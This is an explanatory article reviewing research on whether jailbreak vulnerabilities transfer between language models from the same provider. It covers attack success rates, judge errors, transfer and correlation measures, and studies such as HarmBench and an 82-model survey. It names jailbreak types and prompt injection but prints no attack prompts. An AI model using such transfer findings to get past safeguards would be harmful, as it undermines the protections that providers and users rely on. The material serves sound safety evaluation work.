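# Do AI models from the same provider share jailbreak vulnerabilities?

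## What it means for two models to share jailbreak vulnerabilities

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. Common kinds include role-play, requests in languages that are rare in the training data, and odd strings of characters added to the end of a request. Vassilev uses the broader term "misuse", in a presentation for the US standards agency NIST, for deliberately getting around the technical restrictions an owner has put on a system. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each offer many models, so testers and customers have practical reasons to ask whether a jailbreak that works on one of a company's models will work on the rest. The answer depends partly on what the models have in common besides their provider, and partly on what counts as sharing a vulnerability.

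### How a chat model learns to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, describes how developers build a chat model in stages. During pretraining, a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other content over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained as an assistant. During post-training, the developer trains the base model on example answers, then rewards outputs that people or automatic checks approve of and penalises the others. Post-training includes safety training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals so that it learns to refuse similar requests. A jailbreak exploits the cases that this training failed to cover.

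People who use a company's website interact with a system, meaning a model plus the software around it, which may include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes filters that are language models, including one kind that reads the user's prompt and checks the answer as the main model writes it. The team tested an older filter system on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a newer one on Claude Opus 4. They argued that the change of model hardly affected the comparison, because the strength of the whole system depends largely on the filter. So a shared filter, rather than anything in the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts), can be why two models withstand the same attacks. Surveys do not always separate the filter's effect from the model's. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility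 prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, sent attacks to 82 models and counted a block by the service as a refusal by the model.

### Provider, family and lineage

A provider is the company whose name a model carries. A model family is the set of models released under one product name, such as Llama or Claude. Training lineage is the chain of weights and training data from which a model descends. People use these terms interchangeably because models that share one of the three often share the others, but they don't always.

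Google is one provider with two families, Gemini and Gemma. A single family can also contain several pretraining runs, each a complete training of a base model. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, for example, includes models with 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, which are too different in size to be copies of one set of trained weights. A model can also descend from the work of two companies. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) trained a Qwen model on answers from Meta's Llama, a technique called distillation.

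Two models can differ even when a developer pretrains them on the same data and gives them the same safety training. Each pretraining run can use a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models and found that models that differ only in this seed can fail on different prompts.

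### Three claims that sound alike

The statement that two models share jailbreak vulnerabilities can mean any of these:

- Equal rates: jailbreaks succeed about equally often against both models.
- Same prompts: the prompts that break one model also break the other.
- Transfer: attacks that someone found on one model work when sent to the other.

The usual measure of how often a model breaks is its attack success rate, or ASR:

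ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Comparing attack success rates is harder than it looks because researchers disagree about what counts as an attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods that scored 0.89 and 0.31. The higher score counted a harmful request as answered if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the lower score used a single response per request. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on any one try will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two scores measure different things. Equal success rates for two models are informative only if both models faced the same prompts, with the same number of tries and the same rule for success.

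Even a fair comparison of attack success rates (ASRs) doesn't show whether the same prompts work on both models. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched for "universal" jailbreaks, defined as those with an ASR above 75% in at least one area of misuse, and found none for the latest Claude and GPT models it tested. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore tied at zero, which left no universal jailbreaks to compare between their models.

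To compare prompts, a researcher needs a vulnerability profile, which lists a model's rate of non-refusal on each prompt in a fixed set. Chang and colleagues drew 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, so a model that did not refuse in 15 of its 20 responses to a prompt has a rate of 0.75 for that prompt. Angell and colleagues use a similar but graded measure called "jailbreak strength", which is the average score a judge gives to ten responses, from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully harmful and helpful.

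With profiles in hand, the claim about same prompts becomes a correlation. Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the two models' rates on prompt i, and ā and b̄ for their averages over all prompts. Then

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) ÷ √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² )

The value of r ranges from −1 to 1. It doesn't depend on the models' overall compliance rates, so if model B complies exactly 20 percentage points more often than model A on every prompt, r is still 1. Random variation in the responses lowers r, because even the same model would give slightly different rates if tested again. Chang and colleagues correct for this by dividing r by √(ρ_A × ρ_B), where each ρ measures how well a model's profile from half its responses matches the profile from the other half, adjusted for the smaller samples.

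Transfer has a direction, and so needs a formula of its own:

transfer rate from A to B = attacks that worked on A and also work on B ÷ attacks that worked on A

Suppose model A falls to eight of ten prompts and model B to only two, both among A's eight. Every prompt that works on B transfers to A, but only a quarter of those that work on A transfer to B. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a full grid of such rates, with a row for each source model and a column for each target. (A prompt injection is similar to a jailbreak. It is a set of instructions inserted into an AI agent's input, often in outside content such as an email or web page, that makes the agent break its rules.) The diagonal cells show what happened when the organisers sent attacks back to the models they had broken, where they did not always work again. If only 60% succeed a second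 time on their own source, a transfer rate of 60% to another model is about as high as anyone could expect.

### A ten-prompt example

Suppose models A and B each respond once to the same ten prompts, and five prompts jailbreak each model. Both have an ASR of 50%, but the number of prompts that jailbreak both can be anything from zero to five. If the models fail independently, B should fail on average on half of the five prompts that jailbreak A, which gives an expected overlap of 2.5.

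| Prompts that break both | Transfer rate | Correlation | Probability if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −1.0 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 20% | −0.6 | 9.9% |
| 2 | 40% | −0.2 | 39.7% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.2 | 39.7% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.6 | 9.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 1.0 | 0.4% |

With an overlap of k prompts, the correlation is 0.4k − 1, which is zero at the chance value of 2.5. Unrelated failures would therefore produce a transfer rate of 50% here, although that rate may sound like strong evidence of a common weakness. Ten prompts are also far too few to rule out chance, since an overlap of four or more turns up by luck about one time in ten.

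Two models that rarely fail will often agree by chance. If they refuse at rates m and p, and their failures are independent, they give the same result on a share mp + (1 − m)(1 − p) of prompts. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, uses this formula for correct answers and notes that two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items by chance. Two models that each refuse 95% of attacks would likewise agree on 90.5% of them by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image classifiers with people, corrects for this chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is observed agreement minus expected agreement, divided by one minus expected agreement. In the ten-prompt example, kappa equals the correlation.

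### Why any two models partly agree

Correcting for chance is not enough, because models do not fail independently. Some prompts break almost every model, and others break almost none. In one set of twelve models that Chang and colleagues built, 4.7% of the jailbreak prompts broke every model at least 90% of the time, and another 6.7% broke no model more than 10% of the time. Even models from different pretraining runs on different data had profiles that correlated at 0.779 on average. All 150 models in the experiment had the same design and safety training, so models from separate companies may well agree less. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak robustness, suggests that we should expect some agreement among all language models because they learn to cooperate and to continue a text in the way it began.

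Suppose that, in the ten-prompt example, three prompts break every model, three break none, and each model is broken by two of the remaining four, independently of the other model. Both models still have an ASR of 50%. They now share the three strong prompts and, on average, one more, so the expected overlap is four and the correlation is 0.6, although nothing connects the models except that they are language models.

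A provider effect therefore means that models from the same provider agree more than models from different providers do. The natural measure is the average correlation between same-provider models minus the average correlation between different-provider models, on the same prompts. A high correlation between two Claude models is weak evidence for a provider effect until someone compares it with the correlation between a Claude model and a Gemini model.

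### How judges distort the counts

All of these numbers depend on a judge, the rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. The crudest judges look for stock refusal phrases, while others are language models with a scoring guide. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges with human labels and found substantial differences, even among judges that ran on the same underlying model. Chang and colleagues used a judge that often missed refusals, and after auditing its labels they lowered their models' average non-refusal rate from 0.528 to 0.278.

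An error that hits all models alike does limited harm to a comparison. The trouble starts when a judge reads some models better than others. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation, for a model that attacks truly break with probability α:

expected ASR = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

The true positive rate is the share of successful attacks that the judge correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models both have α = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first model, its true positive rate is 76% and its false positive rate is 16%, for an expected ASR of 0.46. On the second, the rates are 90% and 30%, for an expected ASR of 0.60. Attacks actually succeed equally often on both models, so the 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge.

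Judge errors can make models from the same company look more alike than they are. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two different judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for compliance, an error that was rare with other models. If a company's models all decline in a similarly distinctive way, the judge will make the same mistakes on the same prompts for each of them. Random mistakes have the opposite effect and weaken the correlation between models' vulnerability profiles. Rankings by overall attack success rate (ASR) seem less sensitive to the choice of judge. Across the models that Helm and colleagues tested, ASRs from a phrase-matching judge and a language-model judge correlated at 0.86.

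### Who groups models by provider

Testers use results from a provider's other models to save work. A full safety evaluation can take thousands of prompts, and Helm and colleagues point out that repeating it for every new model and configuration is impractical. One shortcut is to predict a new model's attack success rate (ASR) from the average of its provider's other models, which assumes only that the rates are equal. A tester who skips an attack because it failed on an older model from the same company is making the stronger assumption that the same prompts work on both models.

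Defenders group models so they can reuse a defence, such as a safety instruction tuned on one model and then given to the company's other models. This should work best if the models have the same weak points, which similar attack success rates alone would not ensure.

Customers who want a backup vendor hope for a second model that does not fail when the first one does. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the report on a public attack competition, concluded that models from the same provider have similar vulnerability patterns, and warned of correlated failures across AI systems. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives some idea of how much switching models might help. Uchibeke took attacks that people had written against a payment agent and replayed them on 14 models from 8 companies. Uchibeke's own company sells a security layer for such agents, but successes were counted from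 the transfers themselves, without relying on a judge. Of 2,809 attacks on agents with restricted payment rights, 73 got at least one model to send money to a forbidden recipient, and only one attack succeeded against five models. A customer who switched models would probably escape a known attack, though an attacker could write a new one for the replacement. These totals do not show whether the replacement has to come from another company, because they do not separate switches within a provider from switches to a new one.

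## Surveys across providers: what the company name predicts

Researchers can test whether a company's name predicts vulnerability by attacking many models and checking whether those from the same company get similar scores. In *HarmBench*, an early large comparison, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built a set of 510 harmful requests and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. They reported that attack success rate (ASR) was "highly stable within model families, but highly variable across model families", and concluded that training data and methods matter far more than model size.

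### What HarmBench showed about families

The finding is mainly that larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones in the same family. The team compared six families under four attack methods, and the members of a family were versions of one release with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each family came from a different developer, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of family from the effect of provider.

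The full results allow a broader check. Thirteen models from six families faced all 16 of the text-only methods, one of which consists of simply asking for the harmful content. Averaging each model's ASR over the 16 methods gives these figures:

| Family | Average ASR, from smallest model to largest |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 8%, 8%, 10% |
| Qwen | 34%, 34% |
| Baichuan 2 | 38%, 43% |
| Vicuna | 43%, 40% |
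| Orca 2 | 45%, 45% |
| Koala | 47%, 48% |

A prediction of each model's average based on the other sizes in its family is off by 1.8 percentage points on average, compared with 12.6 points for a prediction based on the mean of the other twelve models. Most of that advantage comes from Llama 2. Without its three models, the errors are 2.0 and 4.7 points, so knowing the family still helps, but much less.

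The Llama 2 results also show why Mazeika and colleagues credited training for a model's resistance to attack. Vicuna and Orca 2 start from Llama 2's pretrained weights, yet attacks succeeded about five times as often against them as against Meta's own chat models of the same size. The team also trained a Mistral base model to resist one automated attack, then compared it with Zephyr, a chat model that another group had made from the same base. The attack succeeded 5.5% of the time against the new model and 69.5% against Zephyr. The protection was fairly specific to that attack, since a method in which a second language model keeps rewording the request still worked 48.0% of the time, against 58.8% for Zephyr.

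Models from the same provider can have similar average ASRs but differ widely on individual attacks. One automated attack had an ASR of 28.5% on the smaller Baichuan 2 model and 49.8% on the larger one. Successive versions of a product can differ even more. Human-written jailbreaks worked 24.5% of the time on the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.8% of the time on the November version, while compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 21.3% to 33.0%.

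HarmBench is less informative about which prompts break a model, because most of its methods write new prompts for each target. Its results by type of harm hint that models from different companies can share weaknesses. Llama 2 and the GPT models were both weakest on misinformation, while Baichuan 2 and another open model, Starling, were both weakest on chemical and biological weapons and drugs.

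### When one company makes the difference

Two surveys from 2026 cover newer models, but both measure refusal of ordinary requests, not resistance to jailbreaks. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares several generations of Llama and Qwen on ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups. Refusal and compliance varied less within each family than between the two. This extends HarmBench's pattern from model sizes to generations, but with so few generations the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for refusing harmless requests and 0.14 for complying with harmful ones).

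*RefusalBench* (2026) measures how often models refuse biology research prompts. Its statistical analysis of 18 models identifies the provider as the main source of differences in refusal, but it compared Anthropic with all other providers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the prompts in the harmless group. Among the 14 models from other companies, overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% and did not cluster by company.

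A survey can show a strong provider effect because a single company is unusual, much as Llama 2 accounts for most of the family effect in HarmBench. A biologist could infer a lot about how often a model will refuse from knowing that it comes from Anthropic, but very little from knowing that it comes from one of the other companies.

### Measuring how differently two models answer

Helm and colleagues ran the survey most directly relevant to provider grouping. They studied 82 models from 24 providers to test whether a model's provider or its behaviour better predicts its weaknesses.

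Helm and colleagues took their 2,622 prompts from *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over several turns, but sent only the final turn of each conversation, as a single message. This made the survey cheaper but left out much of what makes such attacks work. *MultiBreak* reports that some categories of attack that look harmless in a single turn are far more effective over several. The prompts cover eleven kinds of harm, with 254 harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones as a control.

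The central idea is behavioural distance, which is how far apart two models' answers to the same questions lie, measured from the outputs alone. It takes four steps to compute:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar wording and meaning get similar vectors.
2. If a model answered a prompt several times, the researcher averages the vectors. Helm and colleagues collected about one answer per prompt, so there was little to average.
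3. The researcher compares two models' vectors prompt by prompt and combines the differences into a single distance.
4. A technique called multidimensional scaling places every model as a point on a map with a few dimensions, so that distances on the map match the original ones as closely as possible.

Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, give the mathematics. Write x̄(A, j) for the average vector of model A's answers to prompt j. The distance between models A and B is then

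D(A, B) = √( Σⱼ ‖x̄(A, j) − x̄(B, j)‖² )

where the sum runs over all prompts and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The map assigns each model a point z, chosen to minimise

Σ ( ‖z_A − z_B‖ − D(A, B) )²

over all pairs of models.

Behavioural distance reflects both what a model agrees to do and how it writes. Suppose there are two prompts, and each response is represented by a vector of two numbers. Model A refuses both prompts, with the vector (1, 0) each time. Model B refuses the first in the same words but answers the second, with the vector (0, 1), so its distance from A is √(0 + 2), or about 1.41. Model C refuses both prompts in slightly different words, with the vector (0.8, 0.2) each time, so its distance from A is √(0.08 + 0.08) = 0.4. Models A and C have identical vulnerability profiles, but the distance between them is not zero because they phrase their refusals differently.

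Helm and colleagues needed judges only to turn answers into attack success rates (ASR), and they used two. The first counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least ten characters and contained none of 30 refusal phrases. The second, GPT-4o mini, assessed whether answers to a subsample of the prompts gave substantive help. Average ASR was 0.509 under the phrase-matching judge and 0.224 under the model judge.

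Other researchers have found phrase matching unreliable. In HarmBench, a phrase-matching judge agreed with human labels only about 70% of the time, compared with 93% for the judge that Mazeika and colleagues trained. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in languages rare in training data and got an average ASR of 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a model judge. Helm and colleagues' two judges rank models similarly, so the study's comparisons between models are more reliable than its absolute rates.

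### Predicting the success rate of an untested model

The first test was to predict a model's ASR without running the full set of attacks. Three models returned too many errors, which left 79. The team split these at random into 50 whose results it treated as known and 29 whose results it tried to predict, and repeated this 200 times.

The simplest prediction for a new model is the population mean, the average ASR of all 50 known models. The provider baseline is the average of the known models from the same company. The paper calls this the "family" baseline, but the grouping is by company, so Google's Gemini and Gemma models count together. Half of the 24 companies have only one model in the collection. For those models, the provider baseline falls back on the population mean, which limits how accurate the baseline can be.

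Neither guess requires any contact with the new model. The alternatives use a few probes, meaning prompts drawn at random from the full set and sent to it. The obvious way to use five probes is to count how many succeed. This is a noisy estimate: if the true ASR is 0.5, the standard error with five probes is √(0.25 ÷ 5), or about 0.22. The behavioural map makes better use of the same five answers. It places the new model among the known ones and predicts its ASR from its position. Helm and colleagues' combined method takes a weighted average of the two:

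predicted ASR = α × (share of probes that succeeded) + (1 − α) × (prediction from the map)

The researchers used the known models to choose α, the weight given to the direct count. It averaged 17% with one probe, so the prediction came mostly from the map. The average rose to 84% with 50 probes because by then the direct count was accurate.

With five probes, every probe-based method beat the population mean under both judges. The combined method also beat the provider baseline under both judges, and did so with only one probe under the phrase-matching judge. Adding a third component, described below, reduced the average error at five probes to 0.108. These rankings imply an average error above 0.108 for the provider baseline and above 0.125 for the population mean. A company's other models may well provide a reasonable first guess, but five messages to the model itself are more informative.

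The method also did well at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of the models, which a tester might want to defend first. Helm and colleagues measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one. The combined method scored 0.84 with ten probes and 0.94 with 50 probes, which is about 2% of the full set.

Part of the map's success could come from a provider effect. The random splits usually leave some of a model's relatives among the known models, and if those relatives answer in a similar style, the map will place the new model near them. When Helm, Johnson and Priebe tried the same approach on ordinary benchmarks, they removed this possibility by leaving out the new model's entire family. On mathematics problems, the average error was 0.234 for the population mean, 0.167 for a direct count from four questions, and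 0.105 for the map using the same four questions. On legal questions, the figures were 0.093, 0.196 and 0.068. Models outside the family were therefore enough to make a useful prediction, at least for ordinary questions.

The third ingredient in the best predictions is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It gives each language model one number for its susceptibility, s, and each prompt one number for its difficulty, d:

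probability that the prompt succeeds = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s − d))

This formula assumes that prompts rank the same from most to least effective on every model, so it can't represent a weakness specific to one company. Even so, it predicted ASR with an average error of 0.125 from five probes, and it beat the map alone with ten or more. Its success fits with the evidence that some prompts work on nearly every model and others on almost none. It doesn't rule out company-specific weaknesses, because the formula can predict a model's overall rate accurately while getting many individual prompts wrong.

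### Moving a defence from one model to another

Helm and colleagues then tested whether a defence tuned on one model would protect others. The defence puts one worked example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, before every prompt. They collected 220 examples from the answers of five models that attacks rarely succeeded against. Claude 3 Haiku supplied 100 of them, because its refusals tend to include a reason.

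They chose 23 development models, tried all 220 examples on each, and kept the one that reduced that model's ASR most. They then applied these examples to other models and tested them with 550 attacks. For 30 of these targets, at least one development model came from the same company, so the team could compare several ways of choosing which development model's example to use.

Under the phrase-matching judge, a defence from the nearest model on the behavioural map cut the attack success rate by an average of 0.327, compared with 0.286 for a defence from another model by the same provider. The nearest model's defence therefore blocked about four more attacks in every 100 (p = 0.004). Under the model judge, the cuts were 0.221 and 0.212, a difference of about one attack in 100 (p = 0.04).

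More strikingly, under the phrase-matching judge, a defence from the same company did no better than one from a randomly chosen development model (p = 0.98). Under the same judge, a randomly chosen development model's defence did no better than a random untuned example (p = 0.26). For this kind of defence, a company that tuned an example on one of its models would therefore have gained nothing measurable by favouring its own other models.

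The advantage of the nearest model over the same provider is less secure, because it depends on how many dimensions the map has. The team reported these results, with one-sided p-values in brackets:

| Space used to find the nearest model | Extra cut in ASR, phrase-matching judge | Extra cut in ASR, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 0.023 (0.032) | 0.004 (0.28) |
| 2 dimensions | 0.041 (0.005) | 0.015 (0.002) |
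| 3 dimensions | 0.032 (0.007) | 0.010 (0.017) |
| 4 dimensions | 0.025 (0.042) | 0.007 (0.069) |
| 8 dimensions | 0.020 (0.068) | 0.007 (0.096) |
| 16 dimensions | 0.022 (0.058) | 0.007 (0.13) |
| Original distances, no map | 0.026 (0.033) | 0.009 (0.036) |

The nearest model predicts better in all 14 comparisons, but six of the differences aren't significant at the 5% level. The headline gain of 0.041 matches the result for the two-dimensional map, which gives the largest gain under both judges. The eight-dimensional map, the default for the prediction experiments, gives half as large a gain under the phrase-matching judge, and its gain isn't significant under either judge. With only 30 targets, it seems safest to say that behaviour is probably a somewhat better guide than the company name, and that the advantage could be anywhere from trivial to about four points.

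The nearest model won on 14 of the 30 targets, the same-provider model won on eight, and eight were ties. The nearest model's wins were also larger, with a median of 8.7 points against 0.8. Two development models tie whenever the same example is selected for both, and one of the 220 examples was the best available defence for about 40% of the targets. This also weakens the test as evidence against a provider effect, because if one refusal example works well almost everywhere, choosing between companies can't add much.

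The defence also made models refuse more prompts of every kind. When the development models used their own best example, their compliance with 100 harmless prompts fell from 73% to 41% under the phrase-matching judge and from 68% to 47% under the model judge. Harmful answers to attacks that the team had held back from the tuning fell by roughly as much as answers to harmless prompts. So the example seems to have made models more cautious in general, and it probably did little to fix the specific weaknesses that let certain jailbreaks through. Two models can both become more cautious after reading the same refusal without sharing any of those weaknesses.

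The provider baseline and the transferred defences were therefore both tests of how often jailbreaks succeed. Neither shows whether prompts that break one of a company's models also break its others.

### Which models group together

The map can also show whether models gather by company when nobody tells the algorithm who made them. Helm and colleagues applied a standard clustering method, which starts with every model on its own and repeatedly merges the closest groups. To decide how many clusters to keep, they used the silhouette score. For each model, write a for its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b for its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The model's score is

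s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

The score is near 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

Three clusters scored best, with a modest average of 0.250, which means roughly that a model was three-quarters as far from its own cluster as from the next one. Four and five clusters did almost as well, at 0.242 each, so there is nothing special about three. The scores then fell steadily to 0.151 at ten clusters. If models formed neat groups by company, one might expect the score to rise as the number of clusters approached twelve, the number of companies with several models.

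The largest cluster holds 67 of the 82 models and includes most of the providers. The two smaller ones cut across company lines:

- One has three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Inflection 3 Productivity and Zhipu's GLM-5. All have very low success rates and distinctive ways of refusing. None of the other four Claude models in the survey belongs to this cluster.
- The other has twelve models, many of which reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini are here with several Qwen models, two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models and a DeepSeek model. Most of OpenAI's other models are in the main cluster.

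This looks like good evidence that the company name is a poor guide to behaviour, though some of it may come from how the researchers collected the answers.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ASR of exactly zero, and most of its answers were short blocks from a content filter, which the survey counted as refusals. This repeated text would make a model look different from other models in its family in any comparison of wording. Claude 3 Haiku, which usually wrote out its refusals, had an ASR of 0.125. Customers who buy access to both models would see this difference because the filter comes with the service, but it doesn't show that the underlying models would fail on different prompts. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues also could not turn off the filters on Claude and Gemini, so they could not measure those models on their own.

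A similar explanation may apply to the reasoning models. Helm and colleagues limited every answer to 512 tokens (word fragments). A model that reasons first could reach the limit before it gives an answer, and the phrase-matching judge counts anything under ten characters as a failed attack. That could make reasoning models from different companies look alike and unusually safe. It might account for some surprisingly low rates, such as 3.5% for the small Qwen3.5 9B model, although these models may also be better at recognising a harmful request.

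The collection is also ageing. It goes back to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, its newest Claude model is Haiku 4.5, and providers have already withdrawn some of the versions tested. Repeating the tests with current models, a higher token limit and a separate label for filter blocks would show how much of the clustering remains.

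## Errors on ordinary questions as a comparison

Public leaderboards record how hundreds of models answered thousands of test questions, so they offer far more data than any jailbreak survey on whether models from the same company fail in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two of them. One, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, supplied 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. The other, from Stanford, supplied 71 models from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 14,042 questions with four options each.

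### The same wrong answer

To keep shared correct answers from inflating the agreement, Kim and colleagues looked only at the questions that both models got wrong:

error agreement = questions where both give the same wrong answer ÷ questions that both get wrong

Two models that pick wrong options at random will match on 1/(k − 1) of the questions with k options. This chance rate is 1/3 on the Stanford leaderboard and averages 0.127 on Hugging Face, where questions have between three and ten options. The actual match rates averaged 0.60 on Stanford and 0.423 on Hugging Face. Every pair of models on Hugging Face matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the Stanford pairs.

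Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards with a Rasch-like model that gives every answer option its own difficulty. After they subtracted the results predicted from difficulty and ability, the correlation between AI models was much weaker, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the questions.

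The reanalysis also showed that testing only one provider's models can hide the correlation between their errors. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the errors looked uncorrelated, because the method treated any question that all the models missed as hard. The correlation appeared only as the researchers added models from other companies.

### What a shared company adds

Kim and colleagues ran a regression to separate the possible causes. It estimates how strongly each feature of a pair of models is associated with higher error agreement when the other features are held fixed. All pairs faced the same questions, so a wrong option that every model is equally likely to choose can't create a gap between same-company pairs and other pairs.

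Across the 60,726 pairs on Hugging Face, sharing a company added 0.066 to error agreement, and sharing an architecture (the design of the network) added 0.076. So out of 100 questions that both models miss, a shared company goes with about seven more identical wrong answers. For two models of average accuracy and size, the regression predicts:

| What the pair shares | Predicted error agreement |
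|---|---|
| Neither company nor architecture | 0.398 |
| Company only | 0.464 |
| Architecture only | 0.474 |
| Company and architecture | 0.540 |

Error agreement was also higher between more accurate models and between models of similar size. Two models that are each two standard deviations more accurate than average, but share neither company nor architecture, have a predicted error agreement of 0.543, as high as that of two models of average accuracy that share both.

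On the Stanford leaderboard, coming from the same company raised two models' predicted agreement by only 0.022. The regression for those 2,485 pairs had no term for architecture, which companies often keep secret, so the 0.022 includes any effect of a company's models sharing a design. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, predicted agreement rises by 0.136, about six times the company effect.

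These company effects are small compared with the agreement among all models. On Hugging Face, average error agreement was 0.296 above chance, and the company effect is about a fifth of that. On the Stanford leaderboard, it is about a twelfth.

The exact figures call for some caution. The 95% interval for the Hugging Face company effect, 0.060 to 0.072, is probably too narrow, because each model appears in 348 pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent. The sample also includes up to five models from any individual who had adapted other people's models, so some of the "companies" seem to be hobbyists. Architecture is only a rough proxy for training lineage, because two developers can train models of the same design separately.

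Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. Coming from the same company raised the correlation between two models' errors by 0.021, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). They then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Restricting all firms to models from the same company raised that share somewhat, but by far less than having them all use the same model. For this task, using different models seems to matter more than using different companies.

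### Lineage and unexplained matches

Some pairs of models agree far more than a shared company could explain. On the Stanford leaderboard, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the vision model being built on a related text-only model. The average effect of 0.022 for sharing a company therefore covers both closely related models and models with little in common except the company.

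The most similar pair the researchers single out came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and chose the same wrong answer on all but about four of them (99.87% agreement). The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the models. Separately trained models seem unlikely to match this closely. The two may share weights, or the leaderboard may contain a recording error, but both explanations are guesses.

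An earlier study shows what happens when an algorithm groups models by their mistakes. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, took the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test that the Hugging Face leaderboard also uses. For each pair, Bradley counted matching wrong answers and converted the count to a z-score:

z = (observed matches − matches expected by chance) ÷ standard deviation expected by chance

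The lowest z-score was 2.97 and the median was 13.15, so every pair matched more often than expected from random guessing. Modest agreement can produce a large z-score when there are many questions. The median pair had about 4,600 shared errors. With ten options per question, random guessing would produce matches on about 11% of them, and matching on 17% is enough for a z-score of 13.

Bradley then clustered the models by these scores. Anthropic's models formed their own group, and the Llama models mostly fell into two neighbouring groups, one for larger models and one for smaller. The broadest split was between proprietary and open models. These groups match providers more closely than those in the 82-model jailbreak survey, where one Claude model was separate from the other four. However, Llama 3 70B Instruct differed sharply from every other model, including its own base model and its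 successor, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. A different clustering method gave less distinct groups, and Bradley advises against reading the results too precisely.

Some of the matches were not errors. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, but on six of those the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. A faulty answer key creates false agreement, just as a jailbreak judge does when it makes the same mistake about several models.

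Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models in the Hugging Face data too. The clusters seemed to follow who had built the models and how, and did not correspond to overall accuracy or to strength in particular subjects. A model's origin can apparently affect its mistakes, even if much of the raw agreement between models comes from the questions.

### Newer models and other tasks

The leaderboard models are now old, but the company effect looks similarly small in newer ones. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine companies, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen marked each answer right or wrong and correlated those marks between models. On a mixture of benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.528 for models from the same company and 0.459 for models from different companies. On MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.402 and 0.380.

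*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used the same kind of correlation for nine models from seven companies. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The two same-company pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, had correlations of 0.437 and 0.435, while pairs from different companies averaged 0.389. However, the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

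Kohli also calculated how many independent votes such a panel is worth. With k models and an average correlation of φ, the formula is

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

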